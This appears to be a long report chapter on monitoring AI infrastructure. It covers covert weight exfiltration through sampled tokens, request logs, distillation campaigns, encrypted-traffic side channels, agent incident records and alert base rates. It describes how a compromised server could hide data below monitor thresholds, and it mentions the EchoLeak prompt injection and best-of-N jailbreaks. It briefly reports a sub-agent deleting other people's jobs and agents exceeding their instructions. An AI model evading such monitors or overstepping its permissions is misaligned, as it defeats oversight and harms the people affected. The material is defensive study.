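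The main difficulty is that honest servers also produce mismatches. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a busy GPU may add numbers in a different order each time. In the researchers' experiments, this left the choice uncertain for about 2% of tokens. The verification server therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token with that seed, and accepts the token if that likelihood is high enough.

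The researchers then calculate how much an attacker could hide without failing the check. If the verifier would accept any of A tokens at some position, the attacker's choice there carries at most

log₂ A

bits. One acceptable token carries nothing, and two carry one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the average is 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, the example service with a million tokens a second would need almost 13 years to leak 1 TB. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a simplified case, and it requires the person receiving the data not to know the seed. An attacker might also find prompts with more uncertain positions.

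The researchers tested the method on four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, which is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. A service that produces a million tokens a second and checks all of them would get fewer than 10,000 false flags a second at the first rate and 100 at the second.

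These results depend on the attacker being unable to tamper with the log or the verification server, or to predict which replies the server will check. Every outgoing message must also belong to a logged prompt, and the attacker must have no other way to get the weights out, such as physically removing a disk or signalling through the timing of replies. The tests leave out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a smaller model drafts several tokens in advance.

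The same check can expose a server that is running different weights from the trusted copy, but it can't detect a problem that is already in the trusted copy.

### Detecting a patient attacker

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each company to decide how to combine the scores into an alert. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. For every model, this rule raised a false alarm within 250 replies in at least 98% of the harmless test sequences. It also completely missed one of the two attacks they tested.

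Their alternative accumulates evidence from many replies. For each reply, it checks whether there was a mismatch at a position where the two leading candidates were far apart, since rounding errors rarely cause those. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often this happens on an honest server, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a reply without one halves it. On an honest server these changes balance out on average:

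0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "far apart", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that an honest server ever triggers an alarm is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing for errors in estimating q raises this limit to 1%. The guarantee applies only while the model, software and mix of prompts remain as they were when the researchers measured q. A real service changes all three often, so it would have to measure q again.

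The monitor caught every simulated attack by a server that did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. A server that knows the seed can hide data only where the leading candidates are nearly tied, so that its mismatches look like rounding errors. A server that knows the seed seems the more realistic case, since the compromised server normally does the sampling itself. The table shows some of the results and how long leaking 1 TB would take at each rate from the service that generates a million tokens a second.

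| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 replies | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 45.9% | 13.9 years |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% | 7.1 years |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% | 9.8 years |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% | 5.5 years |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% | 8.3 years |

The monitor did badly on the last two models because they produced more mismatches even without an attack, which made it easier for an attacker to hide. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute the result to this design.

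Even the undetected attacks are too slow to be practical for stealing a large model, but they are fast enough to leak small secrets. At 0.0304 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 replies of the length used in the tests.

Anthropic, whose employee Keri Warr co-wrote both papers, has begun to apply the idea. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company reported that it had built a prototype that runs on production inference and checks that replies come from a specific set of weights. It also started to sign all internal token traffic cryptographically so that it can detect changes in transit, and has already found one harmless fault this way. It has not published the prototype's error rates or the share of traffic it checks.

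The same update says that Anthropic plans to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. In May, the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Isolation would remove many routes out of a serving system, but replies would still have to reach customers.

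## What model-serving systems log about requests

The proposed checks for weights hidden in replies need a log of every prompt and reply, and many serving systems don't keep one. Providers record who sent each request, when, and how many tokens it used, for billing and capacity planning. The text itself takes more storage and is far more sensitive, and some business customers' contracts forbid the provider to store it. Security teams therefore tend to know more about who sends requests, when, and how many than about what the requests and replies contain.

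### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a travel company's program asks a hosted model about the weather in Paris, and the model uses a weather tool to answer. The table shows the records this request could leave. The values are invented.

| Stage | Record | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 14:22:07, account acme-travel, key no. 52, address 198.51.100.24, accepted | Provider |
| Inference engine | 0.12 s in the queue, 812 input tokens (640 from the cache), 17 output tokens | Provider |
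| Model version | Requested `large`, served `large-0915` | Both |
| Safety classifier | Cyber misuse: 0.01 | Provider |
| Tool call | `get_weather`, finished in 0.3 s | Customer |

A well-designed gateway logs an identifying number for each API key instead of the key itself, so that people who can read the log can't use the key. The logged IP address usually belongs to the customer's server, so thousands of end users may share one address. The gateway can also log the requests it refuses. A series of refused requests from one address using many different keys suggests that somebody is testing a list of stolen keys.

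The version field holds a name. If somebody replaced the weights behind `large-0915`, the field would stay the same.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt and the reply and estimates how likely they are to involve a particular kind of harm. Its score takes up a few bytes and doesn't reveal the text, so a provider can keep it long after deleting the conversation.

### The inference engine's metrics

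The inference engine vLLM notes the time when a request joins the queue, when its processing starts and when new tokens appear. From these it calculates how long the request spent in the queue, in prefill and in decoding. vLLM's *Metrics* explains that it then publishes the results as totals and distributions for the whole server. These lines come from its sample output, with the model's name shortened:

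```
vllm:num_requests_running{model_name="Llama-3.1-8B"} 8.0
vllm:generation_tokens_total{model_name="Llama-3.1-8B"} 27453.0
vllm:request_success_total{finished_reason="stop",model_name="Llama-3.1-8B"} 1.0
vllm:request_success_total{finished_reason="length",model_name="Llama-3.1-8B"} 131.0
vllm:time_to_first_token_seconds_bucket{le="0.02",model_name="Llama-3.1-8B"} 13.0
vllm:time_to_first_token_seconds_bucket{le="0.04",model_name="Llama-3.1-8B"} 97.0
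```

The last two lines are running totals, so 84 requests waited between 20 and 40 milliseconds for their first token. Of the 132 finished requests, 131 ended because they reached the length limit, which is unusual for conversation and more typical of a speed test. The only identifying label is the model's name, so an analyst would need the gateway's log to find out who sent those 131 requests.

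vLLM also counts how often it can reuse earlier work. During prefill, the engine computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and stores them in the KV cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the engine can take that part from the cache. vLLM counts the tokens it looks up and the tokens it finds. If 1,000 prompts share an 800-token opening and each adds 200 new tokens, the hit rate is close to 80%. A sudden rise could mean that somebody is sending one template over and over, but many ordinary applications put the same long instructions at the start of every prompt.

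### A trace with a tool call

OpenTelemetry has drafted standard names for the fields in traces of AI requests. The sample below is a shortened version of one in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*:

```
span 1  chat gpt-4
        gen_ai.request.model=gpt-4          gen_ai.response.model=gpt-4-0613
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens=47        gen_ai.usage.output_tokens=17
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons=["tool_calls"]

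span 2  execute_tool get_weather
        gen_ai.tool.name=get_weather        gen_ai.tool.type=function

span 3  chat gpt-4
        gen_ai.request.model=gpt-4          gen_ai.response.model=gpt-4-0613
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens=97        gen_ai.usage.output_tokens=52
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons=["stop"]
```

The first span records the model's tool call. In the second, the application runs the tool. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result, and the third span records the model's answer. Even without any text, the token counts show roughly how much the tool returned. The second request to the model contains the first prompt (47 tokens) and the model's tool call (17), which leaves about 33 tokens for the tool's result and its formatting. If an agent's input grew by 30,000 tokens after a tool call, the agent probably read something long.

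The sample has no text because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, prompts, replies, or a tool's arguments and results unless the user opts in. It offers two ways to record this text. An application can put it in the trace, which suits testing, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference in the trace, which suits production. Many operators keep only some of their traces, but the software that uploads text to separate storage should run whether or not the trace is kept, so the text can be stored even when its trace is discarded.

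These traces come from the program that calls the model, so the customer normally holds them. The provider has its own logs, and the response ID can link them to the traces.

The conventions are also still in development, according to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep their current field names by default. Two services may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss the other.

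### Metrics, metadata and content

Operational metrics describe the service as a whole, metadata describes individual requests but leaves out their text, and content is the text itself. The table shows what each type of data can contribute to four common investigations.

| Problem | Operational metrics | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Perhaps a rise in load | New addresses, hours, models or volume for one key | Subjects unrelated to the customer's business |
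| Automated querying | Higher throughput, more cache hits | Even spacing, activity around the clock | One template with small changes |
| Copying a model through its replies | Very little on a busy service | Many accounts with shared payment methods or timing | Repeated prompts aimed at one ability |
| Harmful use | Nothing | Classifier scores, earlier violations | The request itself |

A stolen key is easiest to detect when its owner uses it consistently. If all of a key's requests have come from two addresses in Frankfurt for a year, a request from a third address on another continent is reason to call the owner. Theft is much harder to notice when a company has built the key into an app or shared it between teams.

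APIs are built for programs to use, so automated querying isn't suspicious in itself. It matters when the customer bought access for people to use, or when the queries together do something that no single query does.

Metadata is least useful for detecting harmful use. A customer fixing a web server and a customer planning to break into one may both send 900 tokens and receive 1,200. A provider that keeps classifier scores can count how often it has flagged an account, but if it no longer has the text, it can't check whether the flags were correct.

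### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one model on the replies of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A competitor can use it to copy some of a model's abilities without accessing the weights, so no file access or large transfer appears in the records described in earlier sections.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distillation attacks on its Claude models. According to the post, the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

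| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
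| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It says the companies used resellers whose networks spread requests across Anthropic's API and other firms' cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as fast as Anthropic banned them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

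The averages help explain why this was hard to detect. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Even if they all fell within one month, that would be about 22 a day, well within normal use. The total would also be hard to find in operational metrics. At 1,000 tokens per reply, the campaign would come to 16 billion tokens, and a service producing a million tokens a second generates that many in about four and a half hours.

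Anthropic looked for links between accounts by comparing network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. It also examined the prompts. One was an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A single prompt like that is harmless, but Anthropic says it received variations tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other prompts were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful as training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

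The case is good evidence that metadata can connect accounts that look unremarkable individually, but weaker evidence of who did what, because outsiders can check few of the details. The post contains no addresses, account records or campaign dates, and doesn't explain how Anthropic separated distillation from the resellers' other traffic. Anthropic says that industry partners confirmed some of its attributions and that it is sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, but it has not made these public. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips.

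Request logs also don't record what users do with the replies, so they can show that an account collected a million answers but not that anyone trained a model on them. Anthropic inferred the training from the kinds of prompts, their timing and the identity of the users. Its new defences include classifiers for suspicious patterns and stricter checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts. The post doesn't report how often these wrongly flag a legitimate customer, such as a company running a large benchmark, as a distiller.

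### How long the text survives

Retention periods limit how far back an investigator can search prompts. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that the company deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days, unless it needs them to meet legal duties or enforce its rules. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that it does not keep conversation content by default, except for certain models. Either way, an investigator who learns of a campaign after three months will probably find little besides metadata. By contrast, the Activity Feed that organisations can read through Anthropic's Compliance API goes back six years.

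Some customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store the prompt or reply after responding. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers, and if the classifiers flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. If they don't flag it at the time of the request, investigators can't read it later. Certain features fall outside the agreement. For example, Anthropic keeps data from batch requests for 29 days.

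Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as one reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. The rule requires conversations with Anthropic's most capable models to be retained for 30 days, even for many customers who previously had no retention. Anthropic says staff cannot read these conversations by default, and that a log they cannot alter records each time reviewers read one.

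Many businesses refused to use Claude Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to do verified testing of the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic has since announced a programme that keeps the data for 30 days on servers the customer chooses. In the meantime, it lets eligible companies use the model without retention.

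OpenAI has promised to keep zero retention for approved business customers and to add a system called Private Safety Processing, which would scan requests over time and report only a label for the type of activity. This would be an attractive compromise if it works, but the system still has to read the text, and OpenAI has not explained in detail how it would do so without exposing that text. It has not published an independent audit either.

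### Requests that the developer cannot read

Ordinary web encryption protects a prompt only on its way to the provider, which has to decrypt it to run the model. With confidential inference, the model runs in a protected environment like those described earlier, where the provider can't read the memory. The gateway can still record the account, the time and the amount of data. To check content, the provider would have to run its classifier inside the protected environment, and the customer could then use attestation to confirm which classifier is running.

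A developer may also lack records of requests to its own models when another company serves them. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, Amazon processes the customer's data and keeps any conversations retained under the 30-day rule. If an attacker splits requests across several platforms, no single company can see the whole pattern unless the companies share their records.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gets no records from people who run the model on their own machines. Those people decide whether to log anything, and someone who wants to misuse the model can turn logging off.

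### What encrypted replies disclose

Outsiders can also learn more from encrypted traffic than customers expect. Most chat services stream a reply in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the length of each piece, so an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can observe the sequence of sizes and delays.

Microsoft (2025) tested whether the topic of a conversation can be inferred from that sequence. The researchers collected replies to 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is ever legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two sets apart from packet sizes and timing alone. For many models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

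Microsoft then projected the results onto 10,000 conversations of which only one is about the target topic. It estimated that, for many models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 50% of such conversations with no false alarms at all. The second half of that claim goes further than the data allow. If n harmless cases produce no false alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about

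3/n

with 95% confidence. Even if the researchers had used all 11,716 unrelated questions for testing, this would be 0.026%, or up to 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, more than the single conversation the eavesdropper wants. Microsoft itself warns that the amount and variety of its data limit these estimates. The leak is well established, but the accuracy of mass surveillance based on it is not.

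The usual fix is to add random text of varying length to each piece of the reply. OpenAI did this first, Microsoft's Azure service copied it, and Mistral added something similar. Providers can also send several tokens at a time. Microsoft says Azure's fix reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) are more cautious in *Whisper Leak*, the technical paper behind the announcement, and conclude that none of the three defences they tested protects completely. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. However, an eavesdropper who only listens sends no requests, so the provider's logs would contain no trace of the attack.

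Shared caches cause a related leak. A prompt that begins with the same text as an earlier one gets its first token sooner, so one customer may be able to work out what another has sent. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying replies to suspected probes to the 97th percentile of uncached response times, while ordinary requests still get faster replies from the cache. Shorter delays left timing differences that an attacker could still measure.

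### Records for investigating an agent

When an agent causes harm, investigators need to know what it had read as well as what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes into faults in how developers built the system, conditions in its environment, and errors in how the agent handled its task. It then identifies records that could distinguish between them. The table compares the main records with what an OpenTelemetry trace contains.

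| Record investigators need | In an OpenTelemetry trace? |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings, such as the seed | Yes, if available |
| Which tools the agent called, and when | Yes, if the application records tool calls |
| User prompts and system instructions | Only if someone has turned on content capture |
| Web pages, emails and other material the agent read | Only with content capture |
| Arguments sent to each tool, and the results | Only with content capture |
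| The model's written reasoning | Only with content capture, and if the provider returns it |
| The tool's permissions and its state before and after | Look in the tool's own logs |
| Recent changes to the model and its surrounding software | Look in the developer's change log |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why logging the content of requests and responses matters. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private information without the user doing anything. A trace with the default settings might record only that the agent read mail and produced a reply. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the output and the model's reasoning. With these, investigators could judge whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised that it wasn't and followed it anyway, although a model's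 written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its answer.

The provider often cannot supply records of what a tool did. Anthropic's shell command tool, for example, runs commands on the customer's machine. The provider sees the command the model requested and whatever result the customer's software sends back, but only the customer can log which files the command changed. OpenTelemetry likewise notes that applications often run tools directly, and asks developers to record those tool calls manually where automatic instrumentation misses them.

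Newer parts of the conventions are meant to connect these pieces. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for telemetry, describes spans for agents and workflows as the greatest departure from conventional tracing. TrueFoundry lists separate operations for creating an agent, invoking it, planning and running a tool. The conventions also cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, and provide for passing the trace's identifier with a call so that records from both sides can join the same trace. This could have helped in the Anthropic case in which a sub-agent deleted other people's jobs, but only if the monitoring had covered sub-agents.

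Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete agent logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. They recommend keeping logs longer for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong. Incident reports would contain edited extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, and suggest strict rules about who can have one.

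## Collecting the records and turning them into alerts

Even a complete agent log covers only part of an incident. Investigators also need the process, storage and network records from the same minutes. Different systems produce these records in different formats, so operators use a shared pipeline to collect, store and search them.

### From the node to the archive

In NVIDIA's reference design, a program called a collector runs on every node. It gathers the node's logs, metrics and traces, adds details about where they came from, and forwards them in batches to a central gateway. The gateway filters the records, samples some of them and sends copies to one or more stores. Kafka, a message queue between the gateway and the stores, holds records temporarily so that a burst from a large GPU cluster doesn't overload the stores.

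Logs, metrics and traces each have a short-term store that keeps data for one to two weeks and feeds the dashboards and alerts. A cheaper archive keeps data for months to years for use in investigations.

Anything the gateway filters out is missing from every store. Someone who can edit the filter rules can suppress a record without altering a log, so a security team should set an alert for changes to those rules.

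When records arrive faster than the detection software can process them, the operator must choose what to delay or lose. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested three policies in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 employees, 166 machines and 35 log sources. Queueing every event preserved all the records but delayed detection by hours. Dropping events reduced detections proportionally. Dropping only the performance-monitoring records, 14% of the total, had no measurable effect on the attacks found.

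### What a SIEM adds

A SIEM converts records from many sources into common fields, indexes them and runs rules over them. A rule might raise an alert when an account gains access to a checkpoint bucket and then reads from it within an hour. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded company logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and used its rules to produce alerts. An investigator could then search for other activity on any machine around the time of each alert.

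Reliability, machine-learning and security teams often keep separate copies of telemetry because they need different parts of it. Machine-learning engineers want loss curves and evaluation results, which they compare over months. NVIDIA recommends that reliability teams use a short list of alerts, each with an owner and a remedy such as replacing a cable. Its starting list includes fan speeds, GPU errors and queue waits but no logins or file reads. NVIDIA also advises these teams to remove signals they don't use, which makes sense for hardware faults. But a security team may need an access record that nobody has looked at for a year.

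NVIDIA's security team analyses network logs alongside access logs in a separate system, according to Grafana Labs' *How NVIDIA’s Threat Hunting process leverages Grafana and Loki for log analysis*. Keeping a separate copy means that an intruder who deletes the reliability team's logs doesn't automatically delete the security team's. But if the GPU readings are in one system and the logins in another, somebody has to connect them before using one to explain the other.

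### From a GPU reading to a person

Suppose GPU 3 on node gpu-12 draws 691 W at 03:14, when the security team expects it to be idle. Finding the person responsible takes four steps.

| Step | Where the link comes from | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 3 to the container in pod `nightly-retrain-x7k2q` | The node's list of assigned GPUs | The operator has not turned on pod labels |
| Pod to the job `nightly-retrain` | Kubernetes' record of the pod's owner | Kubernetes has deleted the pod, or a later pod has the same name |
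| Job to the service account `svc-retrain` | The job's specification | The audit log contains only metadata |
| Service account to a user | The audit event for whoever created the job | Several people share the login that created it |

The first link depends on DCGM Exporter, which publishes DCGM's readings for other software to collect. NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPUs in Kubernetes with DCGM* explains that the exporter finds out which pod has which GPU from the kubelet, Kubernetes' agent on the node, and adds the pod's name to the reading. On a Slurm cluster, the exporter can add job numbers instead, but it needs files that map GPUs to jobs. In *How do you guys track which GPU is used by which job*, an administrator, Maret, could not find an example of how to produce these files, and a reply said that each site has to generate its own. AMD's exporter can attach the job number and the user's name,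 but AMD's *Slurm integration* says these labels are off by default.

The last step, tracing a job to a person, is often the hardest. When a job starts on a schedule, Kubernetes' own job controller creates the pod, so the audit event for the pod contains the controller's account rather than a person's. The investigator has to find the earlier event in which somebody created or changed the schedule. If that person used a login shared by eight engineers, the records identify only the team. Investigators may be able to narrow the list by checking which network address or laptop the login came from.

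### Clocks and reused names

NVIDIA's design links records by timestamps, resource identifiers and trace identifiers. Timestamps and resource identifiers can be misleading. Suppose somebody logs in at 03:14:00 and reads a checkpoint three seconds later. If the storage server's clock is five seconds slow, the read is recorded at 03:13:58, before the login. A rule that matches a login followed by a read would not trigger.

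Clock errors affect GPU readings more when jobs are short. If a GPU starts a new job every three minutes and its clock differs from the scheduler's by five seconds, about 3% of its readings are assigned to the wrong job. The same error hardly matters for a month-long training run.

A reading can also be out of date even when every clock is right. DCGM Exporter collects new readings every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter*, and returns the latest stored value for each request. If a short job finishes between readings, its last power reading could appear under the next job's name.

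Names don't reliably identify Kubernetes objects over longer periods. OpenTelemetry's *Kubernetes* warns that an object's name is unique only at a particular moment, and recommends always recording its UID. Kubernetes generates this identifier for each object to distinguish between similar objects at different times, according to its *Object Names and IDs*. But the pod's UID is an optional label in DCGM Exporter, and leaving it off limits the number of series in the metrics database, because every new combination of labels creates another. With 10,000 GPUs and 50 metrics for each, there are 500,000 series. If each GPU runs ten pods a day and every pod has its own label, there are 5 million new series a day.

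Slurm numbers its jobs and starts over when it reaches a maximum, which was 67,043,328 at one site. SchedMD's *JobId issue after MaxJobId has been reached* explains that `sacct` by default shows only the most recent job with a given number. An investigator who looks up an old job could therefore get someone else's, unless they ask for duplicates and check the submission time. In *New (and recurring) Jobid reuse behavior*, an administrator (rl303f, 2018) reports that restarts made this worse on a cluster that had passed the maximum, because each time Slurm went back to using gaps among the old numbers.

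Missing identity records also make automatic detection worse. In Canale's simulation, removing the list matching devices to people made each employee look like two entities, each with half the evidence. The detector then raised 64% more false alarms.

### How much data

A fleet of 10,000 GPUs with 50 metrics each, sampled once a second, produces

10,000 × 50 × 86,400 = 43.2 billion samples a day

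Prometheus, the open-source database that stores metrics in NVIDIA's design, compresses neighbouring samples together. Prometheus' *Storage* gives an average of one to two bytes per sample, so a day of samples takes 43 to 86 GB. At 1.5 bytes per sample, a day takes about 65 GB and a year about 24 TB, which is small for a company with 10,000 GPUs. At the exporter's default of one sample every 30 seconds, the daily total falls to about 2 GB.

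The same data would take up much more space in a SIEM. Storing each sample as a separate 200-byte event would take 8.6 TB a day, and many SIEM vendors charge by volume. It is usually better to analyse the metrics where they are and send the SIEM only the results, such as one event when a GPU draws power without a job.

### What sampling and short retention remove

Sampling traces misses rare events, just as sampling network packets does. If the gateway keeps one trace in 1,024 at random, an action that occurs 100 times has only a 9% chance of being recorded at least once.

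Counting calls between services can reveal more than sampling them, with fewer records. Canale compared several ways to detect when one service first calls another. A table that counted calls between each pair of services in five-minute windows revealed all 23 new connections and took 19,000 rows a day. Keeping one trace in 1,024 revealed 19 and added 334,000 spans. The table has no details of individual calls, but detecting new connections doesn't require them.

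Short retention limits detection as well as investigation. Prometheus keeps 15 days of data by default. A detector that learns normal behaviour from those 15 days has no record of a monthly job's previous run, so it may flag the same harmless job every time. The archive can help only if it has the original records. If the operator has reduced them to hourly averages to save space, a ten-minute burst may no longer be visible.

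### Why most alarms are false

With the data in one place, a detector can search all of it, and even a small error rate then produces a lot of false alarms. The NVML classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built to recognize training has a false-positive rate of 3.06% and finds 98.9% of training. Suppose it examines 10,000 harmless jobs and one hidden training run, and gives one verdict on each. It raises

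10,000 × 0.0306 = 306

false alarms and, almost certainly, one true one. Only about 0.3% of the alarms are real, although the classifier is right about 97% of the time.

The real number could be higher, because both rates apply to 30-second windows. A harmless job that runs all day has 2,880 windows, and about 88 of them would be flagged at this rate. The operator needs a rule for combining the windows into one verdict on the job, and that rule's error rate may differ from that of a single window.

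The classifier outputs a probability, so an operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more training. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly a three-hundredth of its present level. Verifying a rate that low by the 3/n rule would require some 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, but Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs of non-training work.

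This problem is old. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office that produces a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. The probability that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)]

Here I means that a record belongs to an intrusion, and A means that it sets off an alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, two-thirds of the alarms are real. If the detector finds only 70% of the intrusive records, that share falls only to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of the alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector far more than its ability to find intrusions, and that staff who see mostly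 false alarms soon learn to ignore them. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate needs to be.

### Snowflake's agent sessions

In 2026, the data company Snowflake published rare real-world figures on a detector it had built. The detector reads the whole sequence of an AI agent's actions and looks for people using agents for cyber attacks or other unauthorized work. Staff reviewed 610 internal sessions that it had flagged.

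| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |

Even if every unresolved session were real, 92% of the flags would be false. Most flagged sessions were legitimate work, such as checking permissions or reviewing defences, that resembled an attack. The confirmed cases included blocked attempts, and some involved agents that had apparently exceeded their instructions.

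These are Snowflake's data about its own product, and the company says they don't represent accuracy in production. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many harmful ones the detector missed. It is still useful evidence about what reviewers need. Snowflake found that "mechanism and model confidence were poor substitutes for context", above all for evidence of who had authorized the work.

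### A second signal

Evidence from a different source can reduce false alarms far more than a slightly better classifier. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 jobs also checks which ones read large datasets from storage. This second signal flags 2% of harmless jobs and 90% of hidden training runs. If the two signals are independent and the operator raises an alarm only when both agree, the number of false alarms is

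10,000 × 0.0306 × 0.02 ≈ 6

The chance of detecting the training run falls from 98.9% to 89%, but the share of alarms that are real rises from one in 307 to about one in eight.

Most of this benefit disappears if the same harmless jobs set off both signals. For instance, a nightly job that summarises millions of documents keeps the GPU busy for hours and reads a lot from storage. The table shows how the result depends on the share of the first signal's false alarms that the second repeats.

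| Repeated by the second signal | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 6 | 12.7% |
| 20% | 61 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 153 | 0.6% |

Two readings of the same physical quantity, such as GPU power from NVML and server power from the BMC, are therefore a poor pair for this purpose, though they are useful for checking whether somebody has falsified one of them. A power reading and the scheduler's list of approved jobs are a better pair because they can be wrong for different reasons.

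Requiring two signals also gives an intruder a choice of which one to avoid. Many systems add up evidence instead. One method in Canale's tests gives each person, machine or account a risk score r between 0 and 1, and updates it with every new signal of weight w:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 bring the score to 0.75. The formula treats signals as independent, so ten warnings from one noisy rule would bring it to 99.9%. Canale's improved version reduces the weight of a rule that fires often:

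w = s/(1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's original score and f the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times. When the simulated analysts could tolerate ten false alarms a day, this change raised the share of attacks found from 10% to 49%. Spreading risk between linked people, devices and services helped further. With tuned rules, it raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%.

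### Rules and anomaly detection

A rule describes behaviour that the security team already considers suspicious, while anomaly detection learns what is normal and flags departures from it. Canale compared several versions of both on the same simulated events.

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules on single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
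| Anomaly detection from past behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules with tables, counts and learned exceptions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned rules and anomalies, combined across linked identities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

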